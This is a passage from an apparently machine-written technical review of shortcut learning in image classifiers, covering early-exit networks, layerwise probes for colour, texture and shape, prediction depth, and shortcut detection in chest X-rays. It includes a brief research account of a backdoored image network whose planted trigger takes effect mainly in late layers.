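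Kaya and colleagues found 46 images that only the first internal classifier got right. For some of these, they made heat maps of the areas that influenced each answer. In a picture of a partly peeled banana, the first classifier relied on the overall shape, while the final classifier relied on the exposed top and answered "ice cream". They suggest that later layers pick up fine details that are irrelevant and sometimes misleading. This example fits poorly with the expectation that early layers detect the shortcut and later layers the real object.

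*A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) gives the usual account of overthinking, in which noise in the deeper layers corrupts a correct early prediction. But seven classifiers will make partly different mistakes even if nothing gets corrupted. If an image looks like both a cat and a dog, the prediction may switch between the two labels several times, and one of those answers will be right. In *Adaptive Inference*, Hor, Qian and colleagues (2024) studied families of separate ImageNet networks of different sizes. As many as 42% of a larger network's errors in one family, and 48% in another, were on images that at least one smaller network classified correctly. Because the networks were separate, the larger network's layers could not have overwritten the smaller network's answer. So a figure near 50% does not by itself show that later layers corrupt correct predictions, though this may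 have happened with the banana picture.

### Measuring internal disagreement

An image that suffers destructive overthinking usually gets through the early exits without stopping. Its correct internal answers had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers. Kaya and colleagues therefore devised a second measure, which they call confusion. For each internal classifier, they take the difference between its probability for every label and the final classifier's, ignore the signs, and add the differences up:

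D_i = Σ_c | p_final(c) − p_i(c) |

If an internal classifier gives 20% to cat and 80% to dog, and the final classifier gives 90% to cat and 10% to dog, D_i is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The largest possible value is 2. The confusion score is the sum of D_i over all six internal classifiers, rescaled using the mean and spread of the scores on the training images.

For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, confusion averaged −0.29 when the final answer was right and 0.71 when it was wrong. It also missed fewer errors than ordinary confidence did. Of 4,135 misclassified images, 24% had higher confidence than the average correct answer, but only 5.5% had lower confusion. Calculating confusion requires the final output, so it can be used to flag doubtful answers but not to save computation.

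Confusion would also miss errors where every classifier makes the same wrong prediction. The CIFAR-10 birds that networks misclassify as aeroplanes are probably errors of this kind. If a network classified a landbird as a waterbird at every exit because of the background, the confusion score would be low.

### A planted shortcut that acts late

Kaya and colleagues also tested a network that someone had tampered with during training. It classified ordinary CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy, but labeled almost any image "dog" if it carried a small planted mark, called a trigger. The trigger is an artificial shortcut feature because it is simple and predicts a label, but is unrelated to the object in the picture. If shortcuts always acted early, the first few internal classifiers should have labeled images with the trigger "dog".

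The trigger had little effect before the fourth of the six internal classifiers, which still labeled 87% of the marked images correctly. Accuracy then fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the final classifier. The fourth, fifth and sixth classifiers come about 60%, 75% and 90% of the way through the network's computation, so most of the drop occurred in the last quarter. When the network was allowed to stop early, with a confidence threshold of 0.8, it classified 84% of the marked images correctly. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports a similar benefit for language models given harmful context.

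The result is a clear counterexample to the claim that every shortcut changes the answer early. The early layers must still have carried information about the mark, since it is in the pixels and later layers receive it through them. Kaya and colleagues measured when the answer changed, not when a probe could first detect the mark. If they fitted the internal classifiers only to unmarked images, those classifiers could not have learned what the mark meant, and they would respond only once the backbone had made a marked image resemble a dog.

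A planted trigger also differs from a background in Waterbirds, which usually matches the bird, so a network can use it without contradicting the core feature. Because the trigger has to override a clearly visible object, a marked image is more like the mislabelled images in the 2021 prediction-depth experiments, whose false labels appeared only in later layers. Natural shortcuts might therefore still act earlier than this one, but testing one network with one mark can't show how often they do.

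### What early exits leave out

Even if most images can leave early, it doesn't follow that the later layers add nothing, partly because training with exits changes the backbone. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on several networks, including a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. With an average of a quarter of the full computation, frozen-backbone training reached 10.2% accuracy on ImageNet and joint training reached 50.1%. With the full computation, the frozen backbone did better, at 78.4% compared with 76.4% for joint training. Training the backbone first and then everything together achieved nearly the best result at both levels of computation.

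These classifiers therefore got few correct answers from an ordinary transformer's early layers, and joint training produced many more. Measurements of the backbone confirmed that joint training had changed its features. The early layers kept more information about the input than those in ordinary networks, and the last layers kept less. The exit rate of a jointly trained network is thus poor evidence about which layer determines an ordinary network's answers. Frozen classifiers are better evidence, but the results still depend on which classifier is used. In one test, larger classifiers improved accuracy by up to 7.6 points.

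A recent proof helps to explain why joint training produces early answers. Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, considered residual networks in which every exit's loss counts towards the total with the same weight, γ. They assume that a network could keep reducing its training loss by at least a constant factor per block if it had unlimited blocks. The total loss of a well-trained network then stays below some limit J, however deep the network is. Each exit with a loss above ε uses up at least γε of that total, so the number of such exits can't exceed

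J / (γε)

If J = 2, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, at most 20 exits can have a loss above 0.2, whether the network has 50 blocks or 500. The guarantee covers only the training data. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with networks of 18, 36 and 54 blocks, training accuracy levelled off within 30 blocks, and the three networks had almost the same accuracy at each exit threshold.

The bound grows without limit as γ approaches zero. Ordinary training has no exit losses, so the proof gives no reason to expect early answers from an ordinary network. Joint training adds pressure towards speed by penalising a network for being wrong at an early exit. *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025) goes further and makes early exiting a training objective. Some researchers hoped that such pressure would also discourage shortcuts, and they built it into image networks called OccamNets.

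Choosing the best exit for each image is a separate problem, because it requires knowing the correct label. Hor and colleagues calculated how well a perfect selector could do if it always picked the smallest network that would classify an image correctly. For two families of ImageNet networks, it could match the largest network's accuracy with between 1/63 and 1/44 of the computation, even on conservative assumptions. The networks in these families vary much more in computation than the exits of a single network do, but the reduction also depends on knowing which answers are right.

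Confidence is only a rough substitute for that knowledge. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) shows that overconfident early layers can trigger exits too soon. In Püttschneider and colleagues' experiments, the 54-block network gave increasingly confident wrong answers at later exits for the test images it got wrong, so waiting for more confidence would not have helped with those images.

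Better-calibrated confidence does not fully solve this either. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the images to which it gives 70% confidence. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, point out that an exit rule should also account for whether a later classifier would do better. Some images are "futile", meaning that no exit gets them right. A well-calibrated network tends to give these images low confidence, so it runs them through every layer without any gain in accuracy. Their alternative adjusts confidence to reflect the likely success of later exits as well as the current one, and it was more accurate than calibration for the same amount of computation. They also note that later exits in most networks do better on average but not on every image, so later layers can improve accuracy overall while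 turning some right answers wrong.

In current vision systems, early exits save a useful amount of computation but far less than a perfect selector would. Crupi, Lamberti and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive AI*, ran a four-exit version of MobileNetV2, a compact image network, on a very low-power chip to classify photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The exits came at about 11%, 30%, 55% and 100% of the full computation. Training them jointly worked better than training them one at a time. Average computation fell by 41%, but time fell by 29% and energy by only 24%. Accuracy was about one percentage point below the ordinary network's 80.5%.

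Saving battery power in a camera may justify a one-point drop in average accuracy, but that drop could hide a serious failure on a rare group. In the Waterbirds dataset, only 1.2% of the training images show waterbirds over land. On new images with the same mix, a network could misclassify most of that group and lose only about one point of average accuracy. The later layers could correct those mistakes only if the early classifiers had low enough confidence to pass the images on.

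## Where colour, texture and shape can be read out in image networks

A classifier attached to an early layer can only use features that can be read out from that layer. If the background of a bird photo can be read out there but the bird can't, an image classified there will get the label associated with its background. Several research groups have measured how well probes recover colour, texture and shape from different layers. Their results are the most direct test of the claim that shortcut features become readable before core features, and only the results for colour clearly fit the claim.

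### The layerwise decoding experiment

The researcher fits a separate linear probe for each feature at each layer of a frozen network, so a striped red triangle is labelled "red" for the colour probe and "triangle" for the shape probe. Plotting probe accuracy against layer shows where a feature becomes readable and where, if anywhere, it fades.

The features have to vary independently in the images used to fit the probes. If every triangle were red and no other shape was, a probe could identify triangles by colour alone. Each probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with chance, which is 14.3% for seven colours, and, as with prediction depth, with the accuracy of the same probe on an untrained network.

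Even with both baselines, probe accuracies of 80% for colour and 60% for texture may only mean that the experimenter picked colours that are easy to tell apart. Comparing one feature across layers is safer, though layers also differ in size, and a larger layer gives a linear probe more inputs, which can raise its accuracy.

### Before training

Hermann and Lampinen built a dataset called Trifeature for experiments of this kind. Each image shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours, at a random position and tilt. Each combination has 100 versions, for a total of 100,000 images. They probed the upper layers of two networks. In AlexNet, these were the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it. In a 50-layer ResNet, they were the activations just before and after the final pooling step, which averages over all positions in the image.

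When the weights were random, colour was the easiest feature to decode in both networks, followed by shape and then texture. The networks had not yet learned anything, so this order presumably reflects how well each feature survives random filtering. A random weighted sum over a red patch still differs from one over a blue patch, while fine patterns of dots and stripes are more likely to blur together.

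How well features can be read out also depends on the architecture. On the Navon images, which show large letters made of small ones, probes on the untrained ResNet identified both the large and the small letters with only about 25% accuracy, less than half the figure for AlexNet. Within the untrained AlexNet, probe accuracy for every feature fell through the fully connected layers, so a feature can become harder to read out towards the end of a network without training having removed it.

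Hermann and Lampinen probed only upper layers, so their results show that colour survives to the end of the network, but the evidence that it is prominent near the input comes from other work. In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) cite earlier work that found units in shallow layers more sensitive to colour than those in deeper layers. They also trained BagNet-9, a network that classifies an image from patches nine pixels wide and ignores how the patches are arranged. Its accuracy dropped when they turned the test images grey, and dropped more when they swapped the colour channels, which makes a strawberry blue, for example. A nine-pixel patch is enough to show a colour, so a network can use colour without the later layers that cover whole objects.

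### What training keeps and what it suppresses

Hermann and Lampinen then trained both architectures to classify images by one feature while the other two varied at random. Probes recovered that feature better than they had from the untrained networks, except where they had already recovered it perfectly. Training partly suppressed the two irrelevant features, which probes recovered less well than before but still better than chance.

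Training can also suppress features that predict the label perfectly. In another version of the task, shape and colour always went together, so either one predicted the label. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, but shape was harder to decode than from random weights. When shape and texture went together, shape was easier to decode after training, and texture fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer. In each pair, the feature that was easier to decode before training was also easier to decode afterwards.

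Another experiment used strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single layer can extract. The other half contained a hard feature, whether two particular digits match, which takes more than one layer to compute. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature agreed with the label only 80% of the time, a five-layer network still relied on it. Probes on the last hidden layer could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it, and more powerful probes did little better.

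On Dominoes images, by contrast, Kirichenko and colleagues could often decode a core feature that the network didn't use. Whether an unused core feature stays readable varies with the task, and failing to decode it from a late layer doesn't show that it was hard to compute. Training may have removed it because the shortcut made it redundant.

In the experiment with strings, the network relied on the feature that needs fewer layers. This could reflect a speed bias, but it could also be because that feature was already easier to decode before training. In a related run, probes on the untrained network decoded it with about 75% accuracy and could not decode the hard feature at all.

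### Shape against texture

Whether texture or shape is the shortcut depends on the task. Most people would want a network to recognise a knife by its shape, but telling apart two dog breeds of similar build may depend on their fur. Interest in texture as a shortcut comes from experiments with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. People usually identify this image as a knife, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet more often classify it as an elephant.

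Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether such networks had lost information about shape or kept it without using it. They fitted linear probes to the activations of ImageNet-trained networks, using 1,200 of these images. The images had 16 kinds of shape and 16 kinds of texture, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, probes identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. In ResNet-50, just before pooling, accuracy was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture.

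The networks' own classifications matched the shape far less often than the probes did, 19.3% of the time for AlexNet and 15.7% for ResNet-50. The comparison favours the probes, because Hermann and colleagues had fitted them to images of this kind, whereas the networks had trained on ordinary photographs. Still, shape could be decoded from both networks, though neither used it much when classifying.

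In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture throughout the convolutional layers, although texture became steadily easier to decode. Shape then declined through the fully connected layers as texture continued to rise. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if texture were the shortcut and shortcuts became readable first, since texture would then lead in the early layers and shape would catch up later. Some of the decline in shape might have happened without training, because every feature declined in the untrained AlexNet, but that can't explain the rise in texture. In ResNet-50, shape also became harder to decode after pooling, but the measurements cover only the end of the network, so they don't show which feature was readable first.

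These figures depend on images that are a poor test of texture. A style-transfer program made them using features from an ImageNet-trained network, so they aren't independent of the kind of network being tested. Even people identified the texture only 14.2% of the time when asked to. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the supposed texture fills the background as well as the object and often includes colours and pieces of outline. A probe for "texture" might therefore be detecting fragments of shape.

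Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape, but only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of objects. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. A question about layers therefore has to separate local shape from overall shape, because an early layer can cover a patch small enough to hold the curve of a handle, but the arrangement of handle and blade requires a wider view.

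### Outlines and units, stage by stage

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) defined shape more narrowly, as an object's silhouette regardless of what the object is. They used two methods to look for it in all five stages of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

The first estimates how many of a stage's units (its individual channels) respond to shape and how many to texture. Islam and colleagues repainted photographs with five different textures. Two repainted versions of the same photograph share a shape, while two different objects painted with the same texture share a texture. If a unit encodes shape, its activations should be correlated across pairs that share a shape. For a unit with correlation ρ, the information shared between the two activations is at least

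−½ log(1 − ρ²)

if the activations follow a bell curve. They added up the correlations over all units in a stage and converted the totals into estimated shares for shape, texture and everything else.

The second method tests whether an object's silhouette can be recovered from the activations of one frozen stage. A small convolutional readout is trained on those activations to label each pixel as object or background. A separate readout is trained to label each pixel with its category, such as horse or person. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the total area they cover together, averaged over categories, with 100 being perfect.

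| Stage | Units for shape | Units for texture | Silhouette score | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 70.6 | 50.9 |

The unit shares are closer to the expected pattern, since texture declines with depth and shape increases. But the changes are modest, and texture's share is still about twice that of shape in the last stage. The silhouette becomes readable well before the category does. The silhouette score has levelled off by stage 4, while the category score rises by another 17 points in stage 5.

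Islam and colleagues describe the amount of shape in the early stages as surprising, but the untrained baseline makes it less so. A readout on the last stage of a ResNet-50 with random weights scored 48.0 for silhouettes, more than the trained network's first stage and only a little less than its second. They give no untrained scores for the earlier stages, so it is unclear how much of the early silhouette information comes from training.

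Even setting aside the difference in architecture, the declining share of texture units can be consistent with the AlexNet result, where texture became easier to decode with depth. Many early units may respond consistently to fine patterns without making it easy for a linear probe to sort the patterns into 16 kinds. Later layers could do that sorting with fewer units. Whether texture counts as an early feature then depends on whether "early" refers to the units that respond to it or to the layer where its categories are easiest to separate.

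Early stages also held information that was harder to read out from the last stage. A readout that combined stages 2 to 5 scored 77.3 for silhouettes, compared with 70.6 for stage 5 alone. Along with the loss of shape in AlexNet's final layers, this suggests that a core feature may be easier to read out partway through a network than at the end. In that case, a poor readout at the output would be weak evidence that the network never extracted the feature.

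Islam and colleagues also examined a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images, in which texture no longer predicts the label. In its last stage, 26.2% of units were shape units and 23.3% were texture units, so shape had overtaken texture. In the first three stages, the shares were almost the same as in the ordinary network. If the early layers set the preference for texture or shape, training the network to prefer shape should have changed these shares more. However, the measure is coarse and might miss changes in which textures or outlines the early units respond to.

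### Vision transformers

Work on newer networks gives the claim more support, partly because the experiments separated robust cues from superficial ones. For *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers fitted a linear probe to each layer of 25 pretrained vision transformers to tell patches of the main object from patches of background in ordinary photographs. Accuracy rose over the first few layers, peaked around the middle, and in some models fell again later. Probes on untrained versions of the models were much less accurate.

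The researchers then kept the outlines in the test photographs but filled each region with a random texture or colour. Probes on the best layer of most models still worked well, and for several models the change made no difference. The early-layer probes, which had done better than trivial guesses on ordinary photographs, dropped to about chance. They had in effect learned a shortcut, relying on something that usually accompanies the main object in a photograph, such as a typical texture, instead of its outline.

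Without the altered images, the same probe results would have suggested that the early layers contain some information about objects and backgrounds. A similar check on Waterbirds would be useful, because a probe that appears to detect the bird in an early layer could be detecting a colour or texture common among birds in that dataset.

In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) made a similar distinction for colour, separating the colour visible in an image from the colour an object usually has. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object, turned them grey and evened out the brightness. They then tested whether probes could predict the usual colour of kinds of object they had not been fitted on, such as yellow for a grey banana. For a mid-sized version of DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels, probe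 accuracy at the best layer was 43.8%, compared with 77.0% when the colours were visible and about 14% for always giving the most common answer.

In most of the five transformers tested, accuracy on the grey images improved from the early to the middle layers. It also tended to be higher in layers where probes could better identify the object. So a network can extract the yellow of a banana almost directly from the pixels, but the knowledge that bananas are yellow becomes most accessible in deeper layers. Colour is an early feature only when it is visible in the image, as it would be in a colour shortcut such as a coloured patch in the corner of the training images.

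Individual examples from CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images with captions, appear largely consistent with the claim. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces how features in one layer feed into those in the next. In its mobile phone example, an early feature responds to the phone's uniform blue colour and a middle-layer feature responds to its keypad. For a wall clock, features in the first two layers respond to the background, and features that respond to the numbers appear around layer 6. For an oscilloscope, though, background features are also present in the middle layers. Each example is a single image, so they can't establish how common the pattern is.

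### Linear probes and nearest neighbours

Almost all of these results come from linear probes or small readouts, whereas prediction depth normally uses nearest neighbours. The choice makes a large difference for shape. Hermann and colleagues also compared each of their shape-and-texture images with its five nearest neighbours in a network's activations, excluding images made from the same source pictures. In the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50, the neighbours matched only the image's texture in 60.5% of cases and only its shape in 4.3%. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the figures were 12.6% and 10.2%, and most neighbours matched neither. But a linear probe on that layer of a similar AlexNet identified the shape more than three-quarters of the time.

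A linear probe can pick out the few directions in the activations that carry shape and ignore the rest. A nearest-neighbour comparison uses all the directions, so whatever varies most tends to dominate. The neighbours can also differ greatly between architectures. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared photographs of textures with synthetic versions of them. In three transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, images that were neighbours in one set were usually neighbours in the other. In VGG-19, the only convolutional network tested, the two sets of neighbours barely overlapped.

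A linear probe may therefore be able to read an image's core feature in a layer where the image's nearest neighbours still share only the shortcut with it. Prediction depth would then reflect the neighbours' agreement on the shortcut's label, even though the layer already contained the information needed to correct it.

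## Do examples with a shortcut settle at earlier layers?

Murali and colleagues compared training data with and without a shortcut, measuring where answers settle, not just what a probe can read. Answers settled earlier on average with an easy shortcut, and the researchers propose treating an early peak in prediction depth as a warning sign. Later studies of medical images found shortcuts that show up only in late layers, so a network without an early peak may still have learned a shortcut.

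### Harmful and benign shortcuts

Murali and colleagues call a shortcut harmful if it makes the training task easier for a particular model. Let Ψ be the difficulty, for that model, of predicting the label y from the image X. A shortcut s is harmful if

Ψ(X, y) < Ψ(X, y | do(s))

The term do(s) stands for an intervention that breaks the link between the shortcut and the label, such as giving every Waterbirds photograph a random background. The shortcut is harmful if the intervention makes the task harder, and benign otherwise. Ψ can be any reasonable measure of difficulty, and the paper mostly uses mean prediction depth.

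The same shortcut can be harmful to one model and harmless to another. In one example, the task is to sort even digits from odd ones, and every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner while every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A multilayer perceptron has separate weights for each pixel, so it learns the position of the patch and does badly when the patch moves. A Deep Sets model processes small pieces of the image separately and ignores their order when it combines them, so it can't distinguish the two corners and has to learn the digits.

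*Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, a workshop version of the work by Murali, Puli and colleagues, reserves the word "shortcut" for spurious features that are easier than the core feature. Under that definition, no experiment could find a difficult shortcut. Neither definition settles whether an easier feature lowers accuracy on new images, and the team tested this with Dominoes.

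### Easy and hard shortcuts in Dominoes

The networks were ResNet18s trained on two-class Dominoes images in which the top half, the shortcut, always matched the label. Some of the dataset pairs used for the two halves included KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters. In one version of KMNIST, one class also had a white patch in the corner. The table gives the mean prediction depth of each half when treated as a separate dataset, and the network's accuracy when the top half was blank.

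| Shortcut (mean depth) | Core feature (mean depth) | Core-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 99.0% ± 0.3 |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 50.8% ± 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5.0) | 98.3% ± 1.1 |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5.0) | 50.5% ± 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% ± 0.7 |
| KMNIST with patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.8% ± 20.0 |

When the shortcut was harder than the core feature, the networks did not use it, even though it predicted the label perfectly. When the shortcut was easier, core-only accuracy usually fell to chance, about 50%. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images was about 99% or higher in all six cases, so a standard test would not have revealed the difference.

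The last row is an exception. Core-only accuracy averaged 69% over four runs, with a spread of 20 points, which suggests that some networks relied on the patch much more than others. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the small gap between the two mean depths, only 1.1 layers. They argue that when two features are about equally easy, the random starting weights can determine which one a network learns. However, with a gap of 1.7 layers, the networks relied on MNIST over Fashion MNIST in every run, so the explanation depends on a small difference between gaps, observed in very few cases.

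This is some of their best evidence, because the depth of each half predicted a separate outcome, namely which half a network would use when it had both. But the depths match those they report for VGG16 on the full datasets, while the Dominoes networks were ResNet18s that saw only two classes from each. Since they define difficulty for a particular model and dataset, they should ideally have measured it with ResNet18 on the same two-class tasks. The order would probably be similar, since telling a zero from a one is surely easier than telling an aeroplane from a car, but the gaps between depths might differ.

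The results also depend on a perfect correlation between shortcut and label. In their own Dominoes experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks learned the core feature well when the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images. The digits were just as easy to recognise, but they predicted the wrong label for the exceptions, so learning the other half of the image improved the fit to the training data. The starting weights also matter. *Complexity Matters* (2024) used digits or clothes as the shortcut and vehicles as the core feature, and found that pretrained networks were more robust to shortcuts of different difficulty.

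### From a white patch to chest X-rays

In a simpler test, Murali and colleagues added a white patch to KMNIST images, in a different position for each of the ten classes. VGG16's mean prediction depth was 1.06 with the patch and 5.25 without it. The network trained with patches classified only about 8% of the original images correctly, slightly worse than guessing, while the one trained without them classified about 98% correctly.

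They then built two sets of chest X-rays in which the source of an image predicted its label. In the first, the COVID-19 images came from collections on GitHub and the negative ones from a hospital dataset. In the second, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one dataset and 90% of the healthy images from another. A network could do well on either set by recognising a scanner or a hospital's markings on the image. In both cases, prediction depths in a 121-layer DenseNet peaked sharply between layers 1 and 4. The researchers considered this suspicious because both diseases are hard for people to diagnose from an X-ray.

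The researchers' most realistic case is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain, so a network can learn to look for the tube. The AUC, the chance that a network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for diseased patients with drains and 0.74 for those without, using the same healthy patients for both. Mean prediction depth was 53.4 on a dataset in which every diseased patient had a drain and 75.3 on one in which none did.

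The difference in AUC is good evidence that the network used drains or something that accompanies them. The difference in prediction depth is harder to interpret, because patients with and without drains may differ in how visible the collapse is, and that could change the depth even if the network didn't use the drains.

An experiment with animal photographs comes closer to the intervention in the definition. The training images showed cows on grass and birds on water 90% of the time. A ResNet-18 reached 97.2% accuracy on them but only 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds reversed, and its prediction depths peaked at layer 1. Balancing the backgrounds in the training set raised accuracy on the reversed images to 80.2% and moved the depths towards later layers, as the definition requires of a harmful shortcut.

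All of these comparisons are between datasets. They don't show how prediction depth compares for images of a cow on grass and a cow on water within one network, or whether the early layers predict "bird" for the cow on water. Comparing such images within one network would directly test whether the examples it answers by a shortcut are the ones that settle early.

### Usable information

Murali and colleagues also connect prediction depth with usable information, the amount that a given family of models can learn about a label from an image. Encrypting an image preserves all its information in the ordinary mathematical sense, but leaves very little that an image network can use. For an image x with label y, the measure is

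PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g′ is a model trained on the images, and g is a model trained on blank inputs, so g can learn only how common each label is. With two equally common labels, g gives the correct one a probability of 50%. If g′ gives it 95%, the image provides about 0.93 bits of usable information. If g′ gives it 60%, the image provides about 0.26 bits.

The first term is the same with or without the shortcut, so the comparison uses averages of the second, where values closer to zero mean more usable information. For the X-rays, the average was −0.117 with drains and −0.232 without. For KMNIST, it was −0.002 with the patch and −0.059 without. In base 2, the X-ray figures mean the right label typically got a probability of about 92% with drains and 85% without.

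They also offer a proof that a dataset whose images settle early enough has more usable information than one whose images settle late. Suppose that all but a fraction ψ of the first dataset settles by layer L, and all but the same fraction of the second settles after layer K. Each of the N layers adds between τ and ε of the information that a nearest-neighbour classifier can use. The proof's two bounds give the result if

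(K − L)τ ≥ (N − K)ε + ψ · max(−log p(y))

where p(y) is the frequency of a label. The gap between the datasets must therefore be large compared with the number of layers after K. The paper's stated assumptions don't guarantee this. If L and K are equal, for example, the left side is zero.

Even with a large enough gap, the proof doesn't identify a shortcut, because it doesn't rely on one dataset containing a spurious feature. It would apply equally to two datasets without shortcuts if one were easier than the other. The researchers found the same relationship within four ordinary image datasets, where images with greater prediction depth had less usable information.

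### What an early peak can mean

An early peak in prediction depth shows that the network finds many images easy, but they may be easy without a shortcut. MNIST digits, for example, had a mean depth of 2.2 with no planted shortcut. Judging whether a peak is suspicious therefore requires an independent estimate of how hard the task should be. Radiologists' difficulty with pneumothorax is a reasonable guide, but networks may detect some genuine signs of disease more easily than people do.

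Using depth as a detector is also somewhat circular. If Ψ is prediction depth, a shortcut counts as harmful only if it lowers the depth, and a low depth is then the evidence for a harmful shortcut. A shortcut that damaged accuracy without lowering the depth would count as benign. The core-only and reversed-background tests avoid this problem because they measure the damage separately. However, the planted shortcuts were mostly visually simple, so they could not show how often the method would miss a complicated one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that automatic detectors rely on assumptions about the nature of shortcuts, and that these assumptions affect how the detectors can find them.

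The warning sign is a peak near the input, but a harmful shortcut may not produce one, because harm also depends on how difficult the shortcut is relative to the core feature. For example, a shortcut that settles at layer 60 could displace a core feature that would settle at layer 80 without producing a peak in the first few layers.

Prediction depth isn't always necessary for finding easy shortcuts. Murali and colleagues repeated the patch experiment with a group of linear models, using the entropy of their predictions to measure difficulty. Mean entropy was 0.107 with the patch and 1.04 without it, so this method also revealed the shortcut, without using a deep network's layers. It worked less well for chest drains, even after they added a convolutional layer to each model. When they trained this simple type of network to detect drains, its AUC was 0.58, barely better than chance.

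That result supports using a deeper network to look for drains, but it suggests that drains are not a very simple feature. On the pneumothorax data, the DenseNet's prediction depths peaked at layers 4, 40 and 88. The researchers link the first two peaks to spurious features, including drains and simpler marks on the image. The marks may account for the peak at layer 4, and the drains for some of the peak at layer 40, well past the network's first layers.

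They report that the suspicious peaks were visible within two epochs (passes through the training data) in every experiment. On the pneumothorax data, the peaks at layers 4 and 40 appeared in the first epoch and stayed about the same size, while the peak at layer 88 grew. This could give engineers an early warning that accuracy alone would not provide. But the way they measure depth contributes to the pattern, because many hard images still have an undefined depth at that stage and are missing from the early peaks. An easy dataset without a shortcut could also produce an early peak by the second epoch.

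A score based on ease of learning can miss a shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tested two shortcut labels on Waterbirds and scored how readily a network learns each label. The network learned one shortcut faster than the true label and the other more slowly, and the slower one always scored below the true label. The paper attributes this to the large majority of landbirds in the training set, which acts as another shortcut and makes the true label look easy at first. The score measures learning speed, not depth, but a depth detector could have a similar problem if several shortcuts affect the same label.

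### Heat maps as confirmation

To find out what caused an early peak, Murali and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a chosen output. They applied it to a smooth version of the nearest-neighbour classifier attached to an early layer. The resulting heat maps highlighted the white patch in KMNIST, areas outside the lungs in the two-source X-rays, and drains or other marks in the pneumothorax images.

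Such maps can suggest what to test next, but a bright area doesn't establish that the final answer depends on it. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used SHAP instead of Grad-CAM, citing evidence that it works better on images with shortcuts. They also covered parts of the X-rays and measured the effect. A network trained on whole images to detect fluid around the lungs had an AUC of 0.86 when they hid the lungs and 0.47 when they showed only the lungs. It reached 0.91 on a rectangle containing the lungs, so some of the information it used probably lay just outside the lungs' outline.

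Attention maps have the same limitation. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examines the attention heads of a 12-layer transformer, the components that determine how much it draws on each part of an image. In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, one head in layer 8 focused on the corner containing printed text. No head in the first six layers was as narrowly focused. When the researchers replaced the text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs increased by about half in the affected images.

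Switching off that head in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays changed 5% of its answers, but answers for the affected images were no more likely to change than the others. Switching off three heads together changed 10%, again with no sign of an effect specific to the affected images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network also carry the information. Alternatively, the network may not have used the text for its diagnosis. The head already attended to the corner after training on ordinary photographs, before the network had seen any X-ray labels, so this attention alone doesn't show that the network learned to link the text with disease.

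### Shortcuts that appear in later layers

Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, used prediction depth to look for the layers where a shortcut appears. They combined it with KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

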